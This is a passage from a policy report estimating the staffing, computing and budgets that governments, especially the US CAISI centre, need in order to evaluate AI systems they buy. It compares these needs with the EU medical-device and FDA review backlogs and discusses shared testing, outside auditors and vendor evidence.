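The flat $350,000 is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers, as IFP acknowledges. The bigger question is whether enough good people would accept the salary. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000, and the most an ordinary federal employee can receive, including awards and bonuses, at $250,600. If the centre paid everybody that maximum and its other costs per person stayed the same, the $84 million would rise to about $97 million, and its engineers would still earn about half the median at AI companies.

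AISI shows that such a body can recruit on government pay. Its pay ceiling of £145,000 is worth almost the same as the American ceiling of $195,200, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions. But a small institute that works on the most dangerous abilities of the newest models can attract people who want to do a few years of public service. Persuading them to test software for benefits claims instead would probably be harder.

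The 8% for computing looks reasonable for routine work and low for worst-case testing. It gives the $84 million equipped centre $5.7 million, enough for 71 of the $80,000 agent tests that the example government runs on major releases. The limited centre would have about $1.8 million, enough for 22. But if each run needed 1 billion tokens, one test would cost $1.6 million, and the equipped centre could afford three a year and the limited centre one. Finding the most that a new model can do is a large part of CAISSI's job, so a fixed percentage of the payroll is a risky way to set its computing budget. It would be better to estimate computing from the number of models and the token limit.

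IFP also expects the centre's tests to last for many years before they need major updates, so the staff who build the tests could later run them. This seems optimistic when models improve so quickly. AISI raised its token limits twentyfold on some hacking tasks and reached a very different estimate of what the models could do. If the 70 people who develop tests and standards have to keep replacing old tests, few of them will be free to help the 39 who run the tests.

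IFP points out that its $84 million estimate is on par with peer organisations, and AISI's budget is close, at about $88 million. This match gives the estimate less support than it appears to, because IFP arrived at its staff numbers by talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing the results with the staffing of bodies such as AISI. The two figures were therefore likely to agree. Neither figure comes from records of how long evaluations take.

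IFP also estimates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI evaluation the same share of its government budget as the UK does. Budget share is a fair measure of how much each country cares about the problem, but a poor measure of need, because a thorough test of one model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The need to test purchases does grow with the size of the government, since a larger government usually makes more of them.

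### The same method for the example government

The example's $36 million covers only the 97 evaluators and computing. IFP's method adds costs that any real organisation would have. The total comes to between $47 million and $50 million a year with 10 to 16 managers and support staff, 10% for overheads, 10% for contracts, and the example's own $2.1 million for computing.

A government that wants both kinds of evaluation has to add most of this to the cost of its national institute. An equipped CAISSI and the example government's evaluators would together cost about $131 million to $134 million. If the institute took over all the base-model work of 20 people, it would save about $9 million, and the total would still be over $120 million.

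This is also a rough guide for the United States, although its agencies start more AI uses each year. IFP leaves most purchase testing out of its $84 million. It also assigns few staff to testing models' general abilities because companies already do this well, but it thinks some independent checks would be useful. A purchasing office would want more of those checks.

### What Congress has provided

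For fiscal 2026, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund to spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP therefore estimates the centre's operating budget at about $15 million.

The president's budget for fiscal 2027 requested $27 million, of which $11 million would continue existing work and $16 million would pay for faster tests of new models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The total is very close to the budget of IFP's limited centre. The administration prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, and IFP argues that it is now too small because of those models' hacking abilities.

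In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee offered the centre up to $15 million, 50% more than the last appropriation, even though the same bill cut NIST's main research account by a fifth. But once the loan runs out, $15 million would only keep the centre's budget where it was. The committee also told NIST to use part of the money for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify where chips are, which may be worthwhile but wouldn't pay for any evaluators.

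The table converts each amount into a number of staff, including support staff, using IFP's method. This is the number of people the money would pay for, which may differ from the number the centre employs.

| Funding | Amount a year | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| Appropriation and loan, fiscal 2026 | $15 million | 33 |
| House committee, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | Up to 33 |
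| IFP's limited centre | $26 million | 57 |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million | 185 |

Congress had not settled the amount by early December. The Senate's spending bill for the Commerce Department came out in mid-November, and the stopgap law funding the government in the meantime expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill is only an authorisation.

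This uncertainty also makes planning harder, because a centre that may have money for 22 people or for 59 can't sensibly promise other agencies a specific number of evaluations for the coming year.

### Can other agencies rely on CAISSI?

CAISI's results save an agency work only if the agency can see them and has reason to trust them. Both became harder in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has lost staff and has no permanent leader. A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

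The White House has taken a larger part in running the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal by November.

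The administration's case is about coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. This is plausible, since the centre helps test new models before release, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it takes weeks to reach someone who can act on it. Supporters also think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps more money, which is a serious argument given its budget.

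Critics worry that political officials could change or bury the centre's findings, possibly as a favour to the technology industry. If CAISSI gave a poor score to Anthropic, whose software the administration has ordered agencies to stop using, or a good score to a company on better terms with the White House, a purchasing officer choosing between vendors would have to wonder whether politics had influenced it. Even an honest score might therefore be less useful than the same score from a more independent body.

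An evaluator can be close to the head of government and still be reliable. AISI is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, but it has kept publishing. It released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and outside security experts could judge the work. AISI's private research, however, is open to the same doubts as CAISI's.

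The halt in publishing therefore probably matters more to other agencies than the reporting line does. There could be good reasons for it, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so outsiders can't tell whether security, politics or a lack of staff caused the halt. The Associated Press contrasts the halt with car safety testing, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data.

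The America First Policy Institute, an ally of the administration on AI policy, also wants more protection for the centre. It wants Congress to write the centre into law and give it more money, partly to protect its mission from political turnover under future administrations. It accuses the Biden administration of imposing its own political aims on similar bodies. The proposal would help only in part, because a law can keep the centre open without guaranteeing that anybody will publish its results.

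Independence from the companies can be expensive for evaluators. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so he gave up a great deal of money. American conflict-of-interest rules can require similar sales, and the America First Policy Institute reports that this deters industry experts. Relaxing the rules would make it easier to hire evaluators but would give agencies another reason to doubt the results.

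To reuse a base-model test from CAISSI, the disability agency needs to know which version of the model the centre tested, the settings and token limit, what the tests were, how the model scored, and whether anybody outside the centre changed the report. CAISSI could share this within the government without publishing everything, and keep the dangerous details secret. The agency could then skip part of its own testing, although a claimant who lost an appeal still couldn't check the result.

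## When evaluation limits safe adoption

If the example government's evaluators don't have time to test a new tool, the agency that wants it can wait, or it can start using the tool with little or no testing. Only agencies that wait show up in the queue, so a government that judges its shortage of evaluators by the length of the queue may see no shortage when agencies are bypassing it.

### Signs of a shortage

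| Sign | What the agency may be doing | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A growing queue | Waiting for evaluators | The vendor is slow to provide access |
| A missed deadline | Using the tool before finishing the required checks | A government shutdown or a reorganisation |
| A waiver | Using the tool without one of the checks | The check would do more harm than good |
| A high-risk label removed | Using the tool with less testing | The original label was wrong |
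| Forms completed after deployment | Testing late, or not at all | The agency tested on time and wrote it up late |
| Tests that never change a decision | Testing too lightly to find faults | The agency proposes only good tools |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so a planner should look for several together. Queues can also be hard to see from outside. The Library of Congress runs a test environment where staff can try out AI, and its director of digital strategy said it often gets more proposals than it can support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). No public inventory would include those proposals.

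The last sign is that an agency approves every tool it evaluates, which is the easiest to miss because it looks efficient. Evaluation should sometimes stop a purchase. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that they dropped their suicide-prevention tool because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. If one tool in ten had a disqualifying fault, and the tests reliably found such faults, the chance of 40 tools in a row passing would be about 1.5%. An agency that has approved 40 out of 40 should probably check whether its tests are hard enough.

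### Who met the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave US agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for their high-impact AI uses or end those uses. There seems to be no public count of how many uses met the deadline. The best evidence is in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | Situation soon after the deadline |
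|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Said it had complied. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them. |
| Labor | Said it had complied. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done. |
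| State | Had met some requirements for two uses, but gave no information on appeals for either. It had retired a third. |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed use. It had removed the label from another. |
| Energy | Had removed the label from both of its deployed uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot. |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Did not reply and had not posted an updated inventory. |

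Veterans Affairs and Labor, with 91 uses between them, have the clearest claims to have complied, but a completed form doesn't show how good the tests were. The five departments that did not reply include Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services, which together have 171 of the government's 445 high-impact uses. One of those at Homeland Security is Mobile Fortify, an app that law enforcement agents use to identify people from photographs.

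A shortage of evaluators is only one possible reason for the silence. Homeland Security, for instance, had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the Biden administration's rules.

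The government-wide data are even less complete. AI Analytics found that agencies reported pre-deployment testing as established for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and in progress for 82, and left the answer blank for the other 318. Many of those 318 were still in development, and the question applies only to deployed uses, so not every blank is a failure. The data come from the 2025 inventory and may not include what agencies added around the deadline.

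Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory and found that fewer than 15% had all the required information on risk. That figure measures reporting, and the share that agencies had tested could be much higher.

FedScoop found very few waivers. One was at the Department of Energy, whose Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had not labelled the tool high-impact, so the tool didn't need a waiver. There doesn't seem to be a public count of extensions.

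Removing the label was more common than asking for a waiver. Brookings matched 207 uses that had carried the Biden administration's risk labels in 2024, and 32 of them were not labeled high-impact in 2025. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included tools that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained a label. At Health and Human Services, FedScoop found that none of the four uses with a risk label in 2024 had one in 2025. Much of this reflects OMB's narrower definition, but whatever the reason, evaluators have less required work and the tools stay in use.

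### Late paperwork at the tax agency

According to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), the inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) looked for records of data quality checks on the agency's AI use cases and found testing documents for only one case in five. Managers said that staff had done the checks but had not prioritized documenting them. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

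GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the unit that compiles the IRS's AI inventory lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, some of them part-time, during the cuts of 2025. The inventory had grown from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, and the IRS had not worked out which skills it still needed. The cuts may have contributed to the poor records, but the managers blamed their priorities.

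### Waivers at Homeland Security

A shortage of evaluation staff could make waivers more common. Under OMB's rules, a Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. An agency with nobody free to do an independent review could plausibly argue that waiting for one is such an impediment. The official reason for the waiver would then be operational need, even though the underlying problem was a lack of staff.

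*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security policy goes further. Since September 2026, it has let the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date.

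The policy does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's limits on waiving the minimum practices should still apply. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists annual certification among those limits. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks a competent official could explain away any conflict. The department's own bans are easier to waive because OMB's limits don't cover them.

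### Doing without human review

On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that staff and contract cuts had made it "untenable" to have a person check the AI's work. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back.

Will reports that Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal permissions and the agency had a strong risk framework, had analysed its networks and kept a protected zone inside them. He also wanted continuous monitoring. Rojas was speaking as one official with a background in security, and his remarks don't establish that the department has stopped reviewing AI output. OMB's rules would still require human oversight of the department's four high-impact uses unless it obtained a waiver. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping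 humans in the loop.

An agency that cuts human review still needs evaluators, and probably needs them more. Suppose the disability agency's claims tool makes a serious error on 5% of claims, and caseworkers catch four out of five of those errors, so 1% of claims go wrong. If the agency stops the review, the tool's own rate of serious errors has to fall to 1% to match that.

Showing that a tool has a lower error rate takes more test claims. If a tool makes no serious errors on about 60 varied claims, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. For 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 claims. The example allows 200 claims for each high-tier tool and about 26 minutes to prepare each one, so the extra 100 would take about 43 hours per tool. Monitoring would also have to find errors that caseworkers used to catch, so an agency that cuts caseworkers and evaluators at the same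 time loses both checks.

### What else slows adoption

More evaluators will not speed up a purchase if another step takes longer. An ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation.

In the example, increasing the high-tier team from 34 people to 40 cuts the average time in evaluation from 2 months to 0.4. If evaluation starts after a 24-month contract process, total time falls from 26 months to 24.4, or 6%. If the agency tests products while it is still working on the contract, the larger team may save no time, but the extra evaluators could still stop the agency from signing for a bad product.

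The result is very different when buying is quick. If the agency can order the tool through an existing contract in one month, the same six people cut the total from 3 months to 1.4. GSA's government-wide deals are meant to make such orders easier. The faster agencies can buy AI, the more likely evaluation is to become the slowest step.

Brookings identifies several other obstacles:

- **Funding.** The budget process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.
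- **Culture.** Technologists who had expanded a pilot successfully said it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment.
- **Staffing.** Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

The staffing problem overlaps with the shortage of evaluators because the same engineers could build AI tools, help buy them or test them. An agency that moves its only data scientist into evaluation may make its tools safer but adopt fewer of them. Evaluation might reduce cultural resistance to adoption, though, since a cautious manager could use good test results to justify adopting a tool.

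Some AI projects face obstacles that evaluators cannot remove, such as a high price or a lack of staff to act on the AI's output. The Army rejected a proposal for AI targeting on its XM-30 combat vehicle that included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle a year, or over $500 million a year in total. FedScoop reports that an IRS official told GAO the agency might shelve a model that picks tax returns for audit because it may no longer have the staff to do the audits.

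Brookings found that nearly 60% of US use cases with a known stage were pilots or still in development, which it takes as a sign of rapid growth. Many of these are probably waiting for money, data or a decision rather than testing.

There is limited American evidence that a shortage of evaluators delays AI adoption. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told GAO that a lack of experts had delayed its work, but nobody has measured how much faster agencies would adopt AI with more evaluators. There is better evidence that agencies use AI without completing the required checks, or at least without recording them.

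### Three shocks to the example government

The example government plans for ten new high-tier cases a month and has 40 people evaluating them, enough for 12.5 cases a month. If arrivals exceed that capacity, the queue keeps growing, so the queueing formula used earlier doesn't apply.

**Arrivals double.** If 20 cases arrive each month, the team falls behind by 7.5 a month. After a year it has evaluated 150 of 240 cases, and 90 are waiting. That is about seven months of work. The government can respond in three ways:

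| Response | Cases waiting after a year | Untested cases in use | Hours per evaluated case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold each case until somebody has tested it | 90 | 0 | 400 |
| Release the cases that the team can't reach | 0 | 90 | 400 |
| Test every case less thoroughly | 0 | 0 | 250 |

The shortage is the same size in each row, but a report on delays would show only the first. Cutting 150 hours from each case would remove more time than the example allows for user testing and 18 months of monitoring combined (130 hours). An official who saw only the number of finished evaluations would conclude that the team had become much more productive.

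The queue would also last much longer than the surge. If arrivals fell back to ten a month after the first year, the team could clear only 2.5 backlogged cases a month, so clearing all 90 would take three years. To handle 20 cases a month permanently at 80% utilisation, the government would need 80 people on high-tier cases instead of 40.

**A developer retires a model.** About half of the government's 1,500 active use cases run on language models. If 12% of those are high-tier, there are 90 high-tier uses. Suppose 40 of them run on the same model, and its developer gives 30 days' notice before replacing it. Re-evaluating all 40 at 195 hours each would take 7,800 hours.

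The team has about 1,100 spare hours over 30 days, enough for five of the 40. If everybody stopped work on new cases, they could finish 28 in that time and all 40 in about six weeks. By then, around 14 new cases would have piled up, which would take another five or six months to clear.

An agency that waits to adopt a new tool can go on working as before, but waiting when a tool is already in use means switching off something that caseworkers rely on, perhaps after the agency has cut the staff who used to do the job by hand. The agency would then be under much more pressure to move to the new model untested.

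Quick repeats of old tests could make re-evaluation manageable. They take two hours per use, or 80 hours for all 40 uses. If only ten uses had worse results, fully re-evaluating those ten would take 1,950 hours, instead of 7,800 for all 40. But the government can rely less on old tests when it has to switch to another developer's model, since the replacement may fail in ways they don't cover.

A government can lose much of its capacity for high-tier evaluations when a few specialists leave. Each of these evaluations needs 65 hours from engineers and security specialists. Suppose three of the government's seven engineers and security specialists leave. The remaining four have 6,000 productive hours a year, enough for about 92 evaluations. The government has lost only 3% of its 97 evaluators, but its capacity for high-tier evaluations has fallen from 150 a year to 92, or by almost two fifths.

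With 120 cases arriving each year, 14 would be waiting after six months. If replacements started work then and were immediately as good as the people who left, clearing the queue would take nearly six more months. In practice it would take longer, because people who built a test often know things about it that they never wrote down.

### Medical devices in Europe

The European Union has already had a shortage of medical device assessors. Its Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021 and set stricter rules for products from pacemakers to surgical tools. Manufacturers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to assess devices. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules had until 26 May 2024 to get new ones.

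In January 2023 there were 36 notified bodies for these devices. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2023). There were 21,376 old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and the deadline, most of them in the last five months. If their pace didn't change, the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by the deadline.

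The EU could not quickly approve more assessors. Approval took 842 days on average, so an organisation that applied on the day the rules took effect would typically have been approved in September 2023, eight months before the deadline.

The EU postponed the deadline because manufacturers without a valid certificate could not sell their devices, and hospitals might have run short. *EU Commission Updates MDR/IVDR Transitional Provisions* (In Compliance Magazine) gives the new date for the riskiest devices as 31 December 2027 and attributes the delay to the limited capacity of notified bodies. The European Commission had proposed a further year for other devices. It limited the extra time to devices that were safe and whose makers had already taken steps towards the new rules. ANM (2023), the Romanian regulator, told manufacturers that the EU had acted because of an imminent risk of shortages.

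The forecast was fairly accurate. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports a total of 6,978 certificates in February 2024 and 8,900 that June. Without the extension, thousands of devices would probably have lost their certificates.

Capacity did eventually grow. By February 2026 there were 52 notified bodies, 44% more than in early 2023, and they had issued 18,010 certificates. They issued about 150 a month in mid-2022 and averaged about 400 a month after that, so each body was also handling more work. They had received 32,898 applications, but the difference of nearly 15,000 doesn't measure the backlog, because some applications were withdrawn by manufacturers or refused by notified bodies, and one application can lead to several certificates.

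Certification is still slow, and assessors are only partly responsible. In IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of notified bodies said they took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system and product together. On average, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time and notified bodies for 42%. If notified bodies worked twice as fast, certification would take only about a fifth less time. The most common reason for refusing an application was incompleteness.

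Besides causing delays, the new rules led companies to drop products. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules. A queue would not include the devices those companies gave up on.

As in this case, a legal deadline for evaluating AI doesn't create qualified evaluators, and training or approving them can take longer than the deadline allows. When the deadline approaches and the products are already in use, the government will probably postpone it, as the EU has since done with its rules for high-risk AI. AI buyers will probably also lose a lot of time to vendors' missing documents, and having more evaluators would not fix that.

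Device makers could not legally sell a product without a certificate, so people could see in advance that the shortage of assessors would block sales. A US agency can classify its own AI, grant its own waivers and start using a tool before the paperwork is done, so the same shortage would be much easier to overlook.

An extension is also riskier for AI than for medical devices. Old devices had at least passed an assessment under the previous rules, and a pacemaker's design may change little in three and a half years. If an AI developer releases a new base model every six or seven weeks, as the example assumes, that would mean nearly 30 new models in the same period. By the end of the extension, an agency could learn very little about the system it was using from an evaluation done before the extension began.

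### Drug reviews in the United States

American drug review is a more encouraging case. In the early 1990s, the FDA typically took more than two years to approve a standard new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted targets for review times. By the end of the decade, approval typically took a little over a year.

The change suggests that more reviewers can speed up adoption when review is the bottleneck. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra staff, because the targets were introduced at the same time. Targets can also push reviewers to finish while they still have doubts. A government that set a 30-day limit for AI evaluations without hiring anyone might get every evaluation on time but with fewer test cases.

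The FDA also had a much stronger position than most AI evaluators because a company could not sell a new drug without its approval. That gave companies a good reason to pay for faster reviews. An AI vendor has much less reason to pay if its customer can waive the test or remove the label that requires it. A single fee before the sale also would not cover the work, because an AI tool, unlike a drug with a fixed formula, may need new tests within months.

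## Closing a shortage of evaluation capacity

Suppose the example government has 60 of the 97 evaluators it needs. It could hire the other 37 for about $13 million a year. It could also have someone else do part of the work, automate some of it, or buy fewer systems that need testing. The savings below are based on 1,200 hours of evaluation per person a year, and most of them rest on assumptions. Several options would save the same hours, so the savings can't be added up.

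### Sharing tests

GSA runs three tests on a model before agencies can try it on USAi, GSA's shared platform. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, one checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, one measures how well the model answers questions, and one measures how well it withstands attacks by testers. Agency administrators can see the results and choose the model that suits them best on cost, speed, ease of use or bias.

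The example government's staff of 97 already tests each base model once for all agencies. If five agencies each tested all 40 releases, base-model testing would take 100 people instead of 20. A government whose agencies still test base models separately should probably start by sharing that work.

Agencies can also share tests of whole systems. Suppose 70 of the 280 middle-tier uses run on a system that another agency has tested with the same settings. Each of those uses then needs 25 hours of evaluation instead of 80, which reduces the staff needed by about three people.

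The US government already shares security evidence through FedRAMP, its programme for authorising cloud services. An assessor examines a service once, and other agencies can reuse the evidence when they decide whether to authorise it. If FedRAMP let 30 high-tier uses skip their 40-hour security check, the government would save 1,200 hours, or the work of one more person. The real saving is likely smaller, because a secure cloud service can still host a claims tool that shows one claimant another's medical letters, and somebody has to test for that.

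In March 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, agreed to help GSA develop tests closer to agencies' actual work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. This could save agencies time designing tests, but the announcement doesn't commit the centre to running any agency's tests. If good templates saved 20 hours on each high-tier case, the government would need two fewer people.

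In July, NIST (2026) announced AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that goes further because NIST runs the tests itself. An agency can submit private data and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform the task without letting the developers see the data. The disability agency could, in principle, submit a set of claims and find out which base models handle them best.

But AITE is still small. It started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. Its first phase will include only a "very limited number" of new tests and models, according to NIST's road map (2026). NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but it gives no dates for the later phases and says their timing depends on capacity. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, so an agency with a contract to sign next month can't count on a result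 in time.

### Why a shared test can't settle one agency's use

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. This is a general problem with shared tests, and it can be large.

Suppose a model gets 1% of simple disability claims wrong and 15% of complicated ones, which involve several illnesses. In a shared test where 5% of the claims are complicated, its error rate is 1.7%. If 40% of the disability agency's claims are complicated, the same model gets 6.6% of them wrong, nearly four times as many. The rates differ because the shared test had a different mix of claims, not because anyone made a mistake in it.

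The agency's version of the tool may also differ from the one tested. Hugging Face cites a study in which the cost of doing identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups, largely because of the software around the model. Even if the test matched the agency's version exactly, the agency would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable and find out whether caseworkers will notice them.

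Shared results would be more useful if evaluators published the full records of their tests as well as the scores. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may all pay for the same test of the same model, because none of them can build on a single accuracy figure. It recommends a common format for the records. The disability agency could then pick out the complicated claims from another agency's test and recalculate the error rate for its own mix of claims.

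Secrecy can prevent this kind of reuse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework. The administration had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, after a lawsuit over access to information.

### Hiring outside evaluators

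Building tests is probably the easiest work to contract out, since it can often start before a vendor has opened an account. In the example, it takes about 16,500 hours a year. If outside firms did half of it at an assumed $350 an hour, the government would need seven fewer employees and pay the firms about $2.9 million, roughly $500,000 more than those employees would cost.

The US centre has tried this with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. Their first joint test, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 advanced models, which were right about half the time and usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. The government chose the subject, and the questions are private so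 that developers can't train on them.

The partnership began in February 2025 and the test came out in October 2026, 20 months later. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could easily repeat the exercise in any field the government wants. Later tests may well be quicker, but a government that signs its first contract today shouldn't plan on having a new test this year.

Outside firms can also cover a sudden gap. When three of the example government's seven engineers and security specialists left, 14 high-tier cases were waiting after six months. Those cases need about 910 hours of engineering and security work, which would cost about $320,000 at the same rate. A firm can do this work only if the government already has a contract with it and its staff have permission to see the data.

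### Who pays, who chooses and who checks

An auditor has a reason to be lenient when its next contract depends on the company it audits. The main proposals address this in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The AI developer | The AI developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| Proposed federal clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | The government, through accreditation |
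| Agency contract | The buying agency | The buying agency | The agency's own staff |

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House accord on AI safety. The auditor should assess whether a developer's internal controls work against risks such as cyberattacks and models that break into other systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, and the companies aim to have that committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

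The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Even a strict audit would save the example government very little, because it would cover the developer's controls, while the disability agency needs to know about its claims tool. The accord also doesn't promise agencies a copy of the report. The six companies will also compete with governments for some of the same specialists.

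Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain if accreditation became compulsory.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that choose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit. A company could then no longer pick a friendly auditor or threaten to take its business elsewhere. The proposal uses private auditors partly because, in the federation's view, recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral experts.

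The opt-in fee is the weak point, because a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out. Agencies could give developers a commercial reason to join by preferring products from those that take part. The clearinghouse would also need rules for its staff, since an official who assigns audits could favour particular audit firms or developers. It would mostly audit developers, so it might replace part of the 20 people's work on base models but not the caseworkers' tests of a claims tool.

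Other proposals separate funding from control over evaluation in different ways. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for writing the standards that define "safe". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have an independent non-profit run a pooled fund and set rules on who qualifies as an assessor. *Financial Assurance*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), lists the idea of oversight boards like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

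Evaluators who are independent of the developer can still have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that includes METR. He writes that many of them share board members, employ former industry staff and grew with funding from effective altruism, a charitable movement that puts a lot of weight on extreme risks from AI. None of this shows that any particular test was wrong, and people who know how to test advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. But a funder's interests can affect which risks evaluators study, and a funder concerned mainly with catastrophe is unlikely to pay for evaluations of benefits software.

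UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has formed a consortium on AI quality with a trade body for testing and inspection firms, according to IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies. Accreditation could help an agency find a competent firm in the UK's AI assurance market, but it can't by itself stop a vendor from choosing the firm and paying for the report.

The agency contract avoids this problem, but somebody at the agency has to understand the report well enough to reject it. In a high-tier case the agency would still need the 30 hours to define serious errors and the 35 hours to review the evidence and decide, plus time from its claims specialists.

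### Accepting evidence from vendors

Vendors have usually tested their products already, and a buyer can check some of that work more cheaply than it can repeat it.

| Evidence | What the buyer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Speed, capacity and basic functions | Accept after a short trial |
| Scores on public tests of the base model | Use to rule out weak products |
| Results on the vendor's own test cases | Accept for middle-tier uses after rerunning a random sample |
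| Security reports | Accept for parts that haven't changed, then test the agency's own settings and permissions |
| Accuracy on the agency's decisions | Test with private cases |
| Effect on staff and the public | Observe in the agency's own offices |

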